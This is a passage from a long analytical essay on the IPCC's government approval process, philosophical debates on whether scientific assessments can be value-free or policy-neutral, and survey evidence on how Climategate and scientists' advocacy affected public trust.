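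The IPCC was discussing a related conflict of interest at the same session. Its ethics advisers had considered scientists who sit on its elected Bureau and also negotiate for their governments, and a committee concluded that the Panel's authority would be safest if its leaders stayed out of negotiations that use its findings. Some delegations rejected this, saying that developing countries have too few experts to spare them from either job. That is a real difficulty, but the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers its leaders and authors, and would not apply to the delegates who had troubled Stavins.

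The co-chairs, Ottmar Edenhofer, Ramón Pichs-Madruga and Youba Sokona, answered on 28 April in a letter, *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (IPCC, 2014). They acknowledged that they had deleted text because governments were unlikely to approve all of it. But they pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the approved text, and they called the summary "scientifically credible". The Technical Summary and the chapters still contained the deleted findings.

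This is a good answer to the charge that governments wrote the science, but a weaker one to Stavins, who never claimed that the approved sentences were false. The authors could agree to them at one in the morning because they were true and because there might otherwise have been no section at all. Their consent is therefore weak evidence that the summary gave a fair account of the chapter.

Stavins also seems to have overstated a point in the IPCC's favour when he wrote that the approval process had left the full report "completely untouched". According to the IPCC, the Panel noted changes that authors had made to the full report to keep it consistent with the approved summary. The references to income groups that remain in the full report suggest that these changes were fairly minor.

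In a second post, *Understanding the IPCC*, published in Resources, Stavins complained that some commentators had used his letter to attack climate science in general. He stressed that governments had deleted text from his section but never added any. In other sections, governments did get new wording. The draft had stated that cutting fossil fuel subsidies could reduce emissions "at negative social cost", meaning that society would gain even before counting the benefit to the climate. After Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Qatar objected, the summary referred to subsidies in "various sectors" and dropped the claim about cost. Farm subsidies do also cause emissions, but the claim about cost was probably the most useful part of the sentence for a finance minister.

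Government pressure sometimes improved the text. Bolivia objected that many of the draft's routes to low emissions relied on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and that the draft included too little about their risks. The approved summary states that the availability and scale of these technologies are uncertain. Bolivia had political reasons for disliking them, but the warning was sound and policymakers needed it.

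### Whether approval is worth the cost

Stavins himself described the case for approval in his second post. Approval gives the IPCC political credibility that a body of independent scientists would probably lack. It also makes governments pay attention to the report and agree unanimously that climate change is real, is caused by people and poses serious threats. A minister whose delegation approved those sentences can't easily dismiss them later as the opinion of foreign academics.

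Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who were also authors of the report, made a similar argument in *Science*. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, a summary of their article, they thought that approval gives governments some ownership that acceptance alone does not, and that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy.

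The objectors' behaviour in Berlin supports this argument. If approval committed a government to nothing, they would not have spent most of a week opposing a few graphs, or refused even a reference to the chapters. They objected because they expected other governments to quote the summary back at them. The same expectation gives the approved findings their force, so it's hard to see how the IPCC could keep that force without provoking such objections.

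Approval is therefore most useful for findings that every government can accept, such as the human cause of recent warming, and least useful for questions about who should do what. National Geographic (2014) quotes Victor as saying that bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and that he saw no way to fix this. Dubash and his co-authors were more hopeful and wanted scientists to hold more and earlier discussions. That might have helped in Berlin. If authors and delegates had discussed the income groups a year before, they could have prepared several groupings to print side by side, and readers could have seen how the choice of grouping changed the results. Earlier discussions would not have helped with governments that objected to any graph in which they looked bad.

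Edenhofer, an economist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers. In the institute's press release *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the routes to different climate goals, and policymakers to navigators, who choose one. He also warned that the IPCC had to find a way to assess past climate policies in its approved summaries or risk becoming less relevant. The delegates in Berlin, however, mostly fought over the map itself, and philosophers had argued long before 2014 over whether anyone can draw a neutral one.

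Stavins wanted the IPCC to direct the public to the Technical Summary and the summaries of individual chapters, which do not go through government approval. This would be easy, and anyone who wants to know what the scientists concluded about a contested subject should read those documents. But ministers and journalists mostly read the short summary, and the IPCC still puts it through the same approval process.

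### Disputes since 2025

The consensus rule has also prolonged the dispute over the timetable of the seventh assessment. In February 2025, in Hangzhou, governments agreed on the outlines of the three main volumes but not on when to publish them, and they failed again in Lima that October. Three of the countries asking for more time, China, India and Saudi Arabia, had also opposed the income groups. The delegates in Berlin could end a deadlock by deleting the disputed text, but governments can't delete a timetable, and the countries that prefer a later date lose nothing by prolonging the disagreement.

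The United States, which had defended the income groups in Berlin as sound science, has since turned against the IPCC. The Trump administration kept American officials away from the Hangzhou meeting, including Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, who co-chairs Working Group III, the group that met in Berlin. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from the IPCC, although its delegates had approved the summaries of every assessment up to the sixth. The withdrawal weakens the argument that approval binds governments, but the earlier approvals still make it awkward for the United States to claim that it never accepted the findings.

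The US government also produced its own assessment, in nearly the opposite way to the IPCC. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five authors known for doubting mainstream climate assessments, and in July his department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Two of them were John Christy, who had told the 2010 review that IPCC authors neglected alternative views, and Ross McKitrick, whose paper Phil Jones had wanted to keep out of the 2007 assessment. The five concluded that warming would probably do less economic harm than commonly believed. Wright wrote that he had not controlled their conclusions, and the department invited public comments. More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages that accused the five of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting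 other people's research. Because Wright had picked only dissenters, nobody in the group was likely to challenge a weak claim before publication, though there is a case for letting dissenters set out their views at length, since the IPCC has sometimes given them too little room. In August two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the department under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups that advise the government to have a balanced membership and open meetings. The department dissolved the group in September and argued that this ended the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law in how it set up and ran the group, but he did not rule on the science.

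## Whether a scientific assessment can be neutral on policy

In Berlin, governments fought over how to present emissions figures that hardly anyone disputed. Some philosophers think values enter an assessment earlier, when scientists decide they have enough evidence to call something a finding. If these philosophers are right, an IPCC report could lean towards a policy even if its authors were scrupulous and no government changed the text.

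### How sure is sure enough

Their argument concerns inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave it its best-known form. He was unimpressed by the usual reasons for thinking that science involves values, such as that scientists choose what to study and have prejudices like anyone else. A defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic happens before the science begins, and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of the work. Rudner's own argument is about the work itself:

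1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their job.

Rudner pointed out that people would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

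The same reasoning applies to a climate assessment. Suppose the scientists writing one estimate a 70 per cent probability that rainfall in a farming region will fall by at least a fifth by 2050. They can state this as a finding or leave it out, and the government will act on whatever they state. Let p be the probability that rainfall will fall this much, F the loss from acting on the finding if it is false, and M the loss from failing to act if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F if they state the finding and p × M if they leave it out, so they should state it if p is greater than F / (F + M). One ministry would respond to the finding by building a reservoir, and another by paying farmers to leave the land.

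| | Reservoir | Resettling farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting if rainfall holds up (F) | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Cost of not acting if rainfall drops (M) | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected cost of stating the finding (0.3 × F) | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Expected cost of leaving it out (0.7 × M) | $2.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Probability needed to state it, F / (F + M) | 20% | 75% |
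| Verdict | State it | Leave it out |

The evidence is the same in both columns, but the authors should state the finding if they are considering the reservoir and omit it if they are considering the farmers. The dollar figures also depend on an unstated ethical judgement about how much it matters that a family loses its farm for no reason.

Something similar may have happened in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Working Group I left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain. Michael Oppenheimer and others objected that people who govern coastal cities would want to know about a rise of several metres, however unlikely it seemed. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* also cites a later study which concluded that the IPCC tends to "err on the side of least drama". Authors who demand high confidence before they mention a danger are in effect treating a false alarm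 as worse than a missed warning, perhaps without realising it. But the Dutch check of Working Group II's summaries found a slant towards the worst outcomes, so the IPCC doesn't consistently favour one kind of error.

A uniformly high standard of evidence may also be unfair. Ahmad Elabbar, who studied the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts, argues that fixed high standards are unjust where the evidence is unequal. A region with few weather stations and researchers will rarely produce a finding that meets such a standard, even if it faces as much danger as a well-studied region.

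Rudner was mainly concerned with the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, extended his argument to the collection of data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years, and compared their livers with those of untreated rats. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Classing doubtful tissue as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while classing it as cancerous may lead to needlessly strict rules.

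Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but can't take the place of evidence. She doesn't think scientists could hand the ethical judgements to somebody else, because outsiders often don't know enough to see what might go wrong. For example, it took a physicist, Hans Bethe, to work out that a nuclear explosion was extremely unlikely to set fire to the atmosphere.

Douglas's dioxin example can also support her opponents. Industry paid for one of the later readings of the slides, which found less cancer and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Many people would take this as a reason to keep values out of the laboratory. Douglas would answer that the values were there anyway and that it's better to discuss them openly. But if a panel openly gave great weight to the cost of regulation when it counted tumours, people who weighed that cost differently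 would have little use for its count.

### Leaving the verdict to others

The ministries in the rainfall example have the same problem, since no single decision to state or omit the finding suits both. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought this defeated Rudner's first premise. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer of this than a vet inoculating a monkey. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis on everyone's behalf will apply the wrong standard for one of them, and usually can't foresee everyone who will rely on it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should supply probabilities and let each user weigh the consequences of error. The assessment would then give the 70 per cent figure, and one ministry would build its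 reservoir while the other left the farmers where they were.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has to accept the hypothesis that it is 70 per cent, and must again decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. If another reasonable way of analysing the rainfall data gives 80 per cent, and the resettlement ministry needs at least 75 per cent to act, the authors' choice of method decides whether the farmers move.

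Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his position needed a better theory of probability than anyone had and would be hard to put into practice. He also admitted that physics textbooks give Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. He thought these difficulties might refute his own view but could not make Rudner's correct.

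Douglas adds a practical objection. Researchers who study the causes of cancer often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows the error rate well, so it's unreasonable to expect researchers to carry a precise estimate of it through to the final result.

The IPCC partly follows Jeffrey when its authors attach a likelihood to a finding, but the practice is messier than his theory. Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) points out that some IPCC likelihoods come from methods that treat probability as a long-run frequency, and others from methods that treat it as a degree of belief. A ministry that puts an IPCC likelihood into the formula above may therefore not know which kind it has. IPCC authors must also fit their judgement to a fixed scale. If they put a probability between 85 and 95 per cent, they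 have to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and they might naturally consider which word would do more harm if it were wrong. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion partly on such grounds, arguing that advisers can't avoid value judgements for practical reasons.

*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a more recent chapter on Jeffrey's proposal, says it would work only if the choice of method added little uncertainty of its own and neither scientists nor decision-makers were likely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. Climate science does not meet these conditions well. Volunteers in the experiments by Budescu and his colleagues misread the IPCC's likelihood terms even with the definitions in front of them.

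### Hedged findings

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, has a better answer to Rudner than Jeffrey's because it doesn't depend on precise probabilities. Betz agrees that scientists who must give a plain yes or no under uncertainty will have to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle, but he denies that policymakers need a plain yes or no. Scientists can weaken a claim until the evidence fully supports it, by giving a range, saying only that something is possible, or stating an assumption with "if". They can make the claim as secure as the statement that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic, which could strictly speaking be wrong but which ministers don't worry about.

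Betz's model is the guidance on uncertainty that the IPCC adopted after the glacier affair. It distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the best, scientists can give a full probability distribution, and in the worst, they can hardly measure the quantity and should say so. In between, they might know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude. Betz claims that the guidance shows how scientists can avoid arbitrary choices, not that IPCC authors always follow it.

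He wants this because experts who settle a disputed choice by their own values take a decision that belongs to elected governments. In the rainfall example, Betz would have the authors report a probability of 70 to 80 per cent, depending on the method. The reservoir is worth building anywhere in that range, but the range doesn't settle whether to move the farmers. Betz would say that the ministry should decide how much risk to take.

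But authors still have to decide how wide the range should be. If a few specialists defend a method that gives 15 per cent, authors who want to be beyond criticism might report 15 to 80 per cent, which would put even the reservoir in doubt, since it needs 20 per cent. Authors who worry about wasted money might well include the outlying method, while authors who worry about drought might call it unreasonable. Hedging probably still leaves some room for values, though much less than a plain yes or no does.

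Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects that hedging violates a "no-passing-the-buck" principle, under which scientists owe the people they advise their own scientific judgement. Betz had already dealt with a similar complaint by distinguishing a carefully hedged conclusion from uninterpreted data. That distinction is fair, but a minister who asks whether the rains will fail and is told only that they might has some reason to be dissatisfied. Betz acknowledges the worry that very cautious advice might lead to worse decisions or that governments might ignore it, and says that this needs more research.

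A later article, *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, offers a sensible limit by supporting hedging when the plain version of a claim depends on standards that are not widely shared. By that test, authors could state without qualification that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but should hedge their estimates of the harm that a certain amount of warming would do.

### What "neutral" could mean

This philosophical debate is about value-free findings, whereas the IPCC calls itself "policy-neutral". The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown consider that claim extremely misleading and argued in 2017 that misunderstandings of it had damaged the IPCC's image. They advise other scientific bodies to describe their aims more carefully.

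Their objection has roots in a broader criticism of how governments take scientific advice. Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, describe a "linear model" in which scientists supply the facts and politicians then add the values. They think the IPCC has traditionally worked with something like this model, although it suits only problems where the science is fairly certain and people agree on what they want. They argue that if everyone believes an assessment contains only facts, political interests can shape it and still benefit from its scientific authority. What happened in Berlin fits this description fairly well, since readers of the approved summary could not tell that governments had removed the income groups because of the treaty talks.

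The "burning embers" diagram shows how hard it is to say what a neutral assessment must leave out. Working Group II introduced it in 2001 to help governments judge when climate change becomes dangerous, which the UN climate treaty commits them to prevent. Its colours show how impacts grow as temperatures rise, and they blur into each other because the authors used their own judgement to combine uncertain studies of many regions. The authors meant to let governments decide what counted as dangerous, but a reviewer for the US government thought the diagram came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought it put the danger at too high a temperature. When the chapter was updated for the next report, an American reviewer found it almost "theological", and a German one wanted more about the 2°C target. The fifth assessment added dotted lines to mark possible temperature targets. Britain,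 with Slovenia's support, proposed removing them so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.

These reviewers seem to have had different ideas of neutrality. Someone who thinks it means avoiding any value judgement has to reject the whole diagram, because colouring a band red is a judgement about harm. Douglas suggests a more modest meaning, taking a middle position between values that people reasonably dispute. This would permit the diagram, but the middle depends on who takes part. Douglas adds that scientists should not look for a midpoint between racist values and decent ones.

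Havstad and Brown think "neutral" can be defined in a way that is defensible and fits what the IPCC does. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, citing them, describes the IPCC as telling governments that something needs to be done and that they could do various things, but not which of them to choose. On this reading, the IPCC is neutral between responses to climate change, but not on whether to respond at all. This describes the reports more honestly than "never prescriptive" does, and most governments could accept it. But a government that thinks no response is worth the cost would not call the IPCC neutral, and it would have a point, since "something needs to be done" is itself a prescription, if a vague one.

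IPCC authors don't seem to have settled whether their assessments can be neutral on policy. Some of those Torbjørn Gundersen interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant* supported the ideal of value-free science but also expressed views that were hard to reconcile with it.

### The honest broker

Roger Pielke Jr., who took part in the 2010 review, thinks the IPCC can be neutral and should try harder. He describes several roles a scientist can take when advising a government. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as whether floods have become more common. An advocate narrows the government's choice, usually to one favoured policy. An "honest broker" sets out the options, perhaps adding some that nobody had considered, and explains the costs and benefits of each.

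Pielke, in *To Assess or to Advocate*, wants the IPCC to act as an arbiter on factual questions and an honest broker on policy. He thinks that in the sixth assessment Working Group I largely kept to its mandate, but that Working Group II often slipped into advocacy and a narrow group of experts had captured Working Group III. He also criticises the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, for telling the UN climate talks in Baku in 2024 that by far the largest potential in the energy sector lay with renewables, "particularly wind and solar", and that signing up to the Global Methane Pledge could quickly reduce warming. Pielke says a neutral IPCC would also have discussed nuclear power, natural gas and carbon capture.

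Neither of Skea's statements contains a "should", and both can be checked. If wind and solar do have the largest potential, a broker who declined to say so would be withholding a useful finding. Pielke's case is stronger when he looks at the speech as a whole, because Skea announced that he would concentrate on the opportunities and benefits of acting soon. The Dutch agency had criticised this kind of selection in Working Group II's summaries.

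Honest brokering is difficult because the list of options has no natural end. For the dry farming region, a broker could include the reservoir, resettlement, new crops, higher water prices, imported food, and doing nothing. Leaving one out favours the others, but giving a hopeless idea as much space as a good one also misleads. Pielke asks for a "comprehensive" account of costs and benefits, which requires deciding whose costs to count and how much a loss in 2050 matters today. A broker can reduce the problem by recruiting people who disagree with one another, as Pielke recommends, but still has to make these choices.

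### Maps of policy pathways

Ottmar Edenhofer, the Working Group III co-chair who had compared scientists to mapmakers after Berlin, developed the idea with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch in 2015. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes their proposal, in which scientists chart several routes to a goal and help governments think through how goals, means and consequences affect one another. A government that wants to stay below 2°C may learn that one route would use up much of its farmland, and then pick another route or change the goal. Scientists therefore have to show what each route would do to other things people care about, and how it looks to people with different values, rather than just look for the cheapest way to reach a goal set by politicians.

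Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore ask more of an assessment than Pielke does. Pielke's honest broker could list a large bioenergy programme as an option with its costs. Their mapmaker would add that the programme looks attractive to people who give priority to low costs and unattractive to those more concerned about small farmers.

Some critics say that the IPCC has presented too few policy options. Many of the fifth assessment's routes to low emissions relied on bioenergy with carbon capture, which means growing plants for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them. Nobody had tried this on anything like the necessary scale. Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden, among others, suspected modellers of telling politicians that their targets were still within reach. Beck and Oomen argue that the IPCC has become a "corridor-maker", because its economic models are designed to find the cheapest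 route for the world as a whole and leave out more radical possibilities, such as giving up economic growth as a goal. Since 2015 bioenergy with carbon capture has featured more and more in national plans, including scenarios by Britain's National Grid. This doesn't prove that the IPCC caused the increase, since a country with an ambitious target would have had reason to consider the technology anyway.

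Edenhofer and Kowarsch can accept much of this criticism, because the remedy is to add more routes to the map, and modellers have started to explore scenarios that don't assume economies should keep growing. The argument from inductive risk is harder to accommodate. *Climate science advice and values*, a thesis on the IPCC, concludes that their approach tries to escape that argument by leaving the final choice to policymakers, and fails. Each route depends on many smaller decisions about models and data, and scientists can't draw a separate route for each decision. The map can show the large value judgements, such as how to weigh cheap energy against farmland, but many of the small ones will stay hidden in the models.

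### The sentences each would allow

The practical differences are easiest to see in what each of these people might let an assessment say about the farming region:

- Rudner and Douglas would allow a plain finding if the authors explained their standard of proof: *Rainfall will fall by at least a fifth by 2050. We accept this on moderate evidence because an unexpected drought would do more harm than an unnecessary reservoir.*
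- Jeffrey would allow only the probability: *The probability that rainfall will fall by at least a fifth by 2050 is 70 per cent.*
- Betz would allow a claim weak enough to be safe: *Depending on the method, the probability is between 70 and 80 per cent. We cannot rule out values outside this range.*
- Pielke would want a list: *The region could build a reservoir, change its crops, raise the price of water, resettle farmers or do nothing. The costs and benefits of each are as follows.*
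- Edenhofer and Kowarsch would connect the options to values: *If keeping people on the land matters most, the reservoir does better than resettlement. If low public spending matters most, doing nothing may do better than either.*

Havstad and Brown would probably object less to any of these sentences than to calling the report that contained them neutral.

None of these people's positions requires scientists to say that the government should build the reservoir. But Betz would let them say that a measure is advisable given certain values, because such conditional advice doesn't endorse those values. He notes that Douglas also favours conditional advice, so two of the main opponents in this debate could give the same advice. They would still disagree about stating a finding without hedges, which Douglas would sometimes allow and Betz would not.

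The IPCC's binding rule asks for neutrality but lets authors discuss particular policies objectively, so it permits most of these sentences. Approval by governments is a bigger obstacle. Jeffrey's probability is one line that delegates can accept or delete. Pielke's list and Edenhofer's map take up much more space, and some government is likely to dislike one of the options. If it withholds approval until that option is removed, as the objectors in Berlin did over the income groups, the remaining text may look more like advocacy than the draft did.

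## What scandal and advocacy do to trust in scientists

Philosophers disagree about whether an assessment can be neutral, but the usual defence of the IPCC's rule is practical. It holds that scientists who recommend policies lose the public's trust, and that a scandal can destroy what is left of it. The InterAcademy Council assumed something like this in 2010 when it warned the IPCC against advocacy, and many scientists agree. John Kotcher, who studies science communication at George Mason University in Virginia, described "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy" in Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Researchers can test both claims, and most of the tests come from the United States.

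### Americans before and after the emails

The most detailed evidence on Climategate comes from Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and his colleagues, whose 2012 paper, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared two national surveys of American adults. The first had 2,164 respondents in October and November 2008. The second had 1,001 between Christmas Eve 2009 and early January 2010, about five weeks after the emails appeared. The paper also reports some results from a later survey.

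| Share of American adults who | Autumn 2008 | Around New Year 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought people were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried about it | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists as a source of information on it | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Trust in scientists fell by nine points in just over a year, a large drop, but three-quarters of Americans still trusted them. Television weather reporters came next at 56 per cent, then President Obama at 51 and the mainstream media at 36.

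It is less clear how much of the fall was due to the emails. Only 29 per cent of people in the second survey had heard of them, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of that quarter, 53 per cent said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43 per cent said it had made no difference, and 5 per cent said they now trusted scientists more. About 13 per cent of all adults (0.25 × 0.53) therefore said they had lost some trust because of the story.

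Since 13 is more than nine, the emails could account for the whole fall, but only if most of these people had trusted climate scientists before November 2009. Their politics suggest that many had not. Among people who had followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives said it had lowered their trust, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. These percentages are rough, because only about 240 people answered the question.

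Leiserowitz and colleagues also found that age, sex, education, income and race together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in loss of trust, while political ideology and party explained 37 per cent. The best single predictor was an individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action. They concluded that the affair had mainly affected people who were already inclined to doubt global warming.

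The wording of the question is another reason for caution. The interviewers asked whether the stories had *caused* people to trust scientists less. Someone who had distrusted climate scientists for years could easily answer yes to say that the emails had proved them right. So 13 per cent is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

In the second survey, taken before any of the inquiries had reported, 69 per cent of the people following the story agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming look worse. Russell's panel later tested and rejected that accusation. By May 2011, when most of the inquiries had finished, trust was only two points higher, a change that could be due to chance. The inquiries may have prevented a further fall, but the surveys don't show that the inquiries won back many of the people who had lost trust.

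### Other reasons for the fall

Several polls, including one by Gallup in the spring of 2009, had found declining belief in global warming months before the emails appeared. The recession is the obvious explanation. Unemployment in the United States rose from 6.6 per cent in October 2008 to 10 per cent, and psychologists have found that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about jobs tends to displace concern about more distant problems. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite a study by Kahn and Kotchen that found less concern about the environment in counties with higher unemployment. News coverage had also shrunk. In 2009, before the Copenhagen summit, North American newspapers were printing about a third as many stories on global warming as at the 2007 peak.

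These explanations account better for the decline in worry about climate change than for the decline in trust in scientists. Losing a job is a good reason to stop thinking about the climate, but little reason to think less of climate scientists. However, Americans had also lost trust in various other institutions and leaders by early 2010, so a general bad mood may partly explain why they trusted scientists less.

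Jon Krosnick, a Stanford political scientist who runs polls on climate change, thought the emails had little effect and suggested the weather as another cause. He told Big Think that 2008 had been a cooler year and that 2009 had brought the fewest storms since 1997. He argued that people who already distrusted climate scientists relied on what they could see and concluded that warming might have stopped. Leiserowitz and colleagues doubted that the weather could explain much of the decline, since 2009 was slightly warmer than average in the United States and its November was the third warmest on record. The two arguments are partly compatible, because Krosnick meant a cool spell that began before 2009, but neither settles how much people noticed the weather.

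According to The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found from Google search data that public interest in the emails and the Himalayan glacier error faded very quickly. This fits the small number of Americans who had heard of the emails. But searches measure curiosity, and people may stop searching because they have made up their minds.

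The affair may have done more harm among smaller groups with influence over others. Maibach, Witte and Wilson, in *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, surveyed TV weather presenters, who give many Americans their only regular news about the atmosphere. Presenters who had followed the story trusted climate scientists less on average than those who had not (2.8 against 3.2), and they also trusted the IPCC less (2.2 against 2.7). This is one of the few results about trust in the IPCC itself. The story may not have caused the difference, since sceptical presenters had more reason to follow it. Professional training doesn't seem to have protected anyone, since presenters with certificates from professional associations were as likely as the rest to react badly. Their politics, however, made a clear difference.

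Politicians could do more damage than presenters. Senator James Inhofe, the sceptic who had requested the inquiry into NOAA, asked the Department of Justice to open criminal investigations into 17 climate scientists. The emails are unlikely to have changed his mind, but they gave him material to use against the scientists. A scandal that barely changes the average voter's views can still matter a great deal if it helps determined opponents in office, and a national survey will not measure that effect.

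### Dr Wilson's Facebook posts

Kotcher and his colleagues tested the belief about advocacy in an experiment, published in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They ran it in the summer of 2014, as a co-author explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online. Each participant read a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one post from his Facebook page, then rated his credibility.

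The researchers wrote six versions of the post and assigned them at random. In order from the most neutral to the most prescriptive, Wilson:

1. reported a recent scientific finding;
2. discussed the risks and impacts of climate change;
3. discussed the pros and cons of different policies;
4. urged people to act on climate change, without saying how;
5. called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants;
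6. called for more nuclear power stations.

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reported that Wilson lost credibility only when he endorsed nuclear power. His other five posts did not harm his colleagues' credibility either, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in some kinds of advocacy.

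This makes it harder to defend a rule against prescription as a way to protect trust. The IPCC's rule would allow the third post and forbid the fourth, but readers trusted the scientist about equally after either one. The specific recommendation about power plants didn't reduce trust either, though the other specific recommendation did. Skea's remarks in Baku about wind, solar and methane were milder than the power plant recommendation, so on this evidence they probably did little to reduce the American public's trust in him. Acting as an honest broker also seems safe for trust, because readers trusted a scientist who compared policies about as much as one who reported a finding.

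It is less clear why nuclear power was different. It is controversial, but so were limits on power plants in 2014. Readers might have disliked nuclear power itself, or thought that a climate scientist shouldn't recommend reactors. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only one post on each policy.

The experiment makes a collapse in credibility very unlikely, but its sample was small enough that it could easily have missed a small loss. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 206 read each post. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a standard test will usually detect is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. Here that is 0.28, or about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale with a typical spread of answers. A smaller loss might still matter to a scientist who posts every week, or to an organisation whose critics collect such statements.

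*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the study in a commentary but warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" to speak without thinking of the consequences.

### When the subject is the problem

Some of the same researchers tested other issues in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), comparing a scientist who only gave information with one who also supported an uncontroversial solution and one who supported a controversial solution. Supporting a solution sometimes made the scientist more credible, and in one case it made him less so. Readers may think a scientist who makes a recommendation wants to help or wants to persuade them, and their interpretation seems to depend on the issue.

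*Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) found that a scientist who talks about the risks of a controversial issue can change what people think of his politics and credibility, even if he recommends nothing. The IPCC's rule against prescribing policy would not prevent this. If readers associate a danger with one political side, they may assume that a scientist who warns about it belongs to that side.

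An assessment of a contested risk consists largely of warnings, so some readers would take the IPCC for a campaigner even if it removed every "should" from its reports. The rule against prescribing policy may still help, because explicit recommendations might reduce trust further. But scientists have less reason to expect that keeping to the facts will keep them out of political fights. Climategate turned the scientists at CRU into political figures although they were mostly arguing about tree rings and thermometers.

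### What people say they want from scientists

Surveys can also ask people directly whether scientists should take part in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people the same questions between November 2022 and August 2023. They measured trust with 12 questions on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall.

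People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02) and lowest for openness (3.33). Only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. Russell's panel had judged CRU similarly, as honest and capable but not open, although few of those surveyed were probably thinking of CRU. The result suggests that publishing data and answering critics would do more for trust than avoiding policy, since scientists have most to gain on openness.

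Most people did not object to scientists being involved in policy. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. On such questions, roughly half were in favour and about a quarter chose the middle of the scale. Support for scientists telling the public about science was much higher, at 83 per cent.

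People who trusted scientists more were also keener for them to take part, while people on the right and conservatives tended to be against it. The average therefore hides weaker support among people who trust scientists less. The IPCC has most reason to worry about this group, because it can't rely only on the approval of people who already trust scientists. The political divide in trust also varies a great deal by country. In 41 of the 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust and whether people placed themselves on the left or the right, and in some countries in Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa people on the right trusted scientists more. The split that Leiserowitz found over the emails may therefore be partly specific to the United States.

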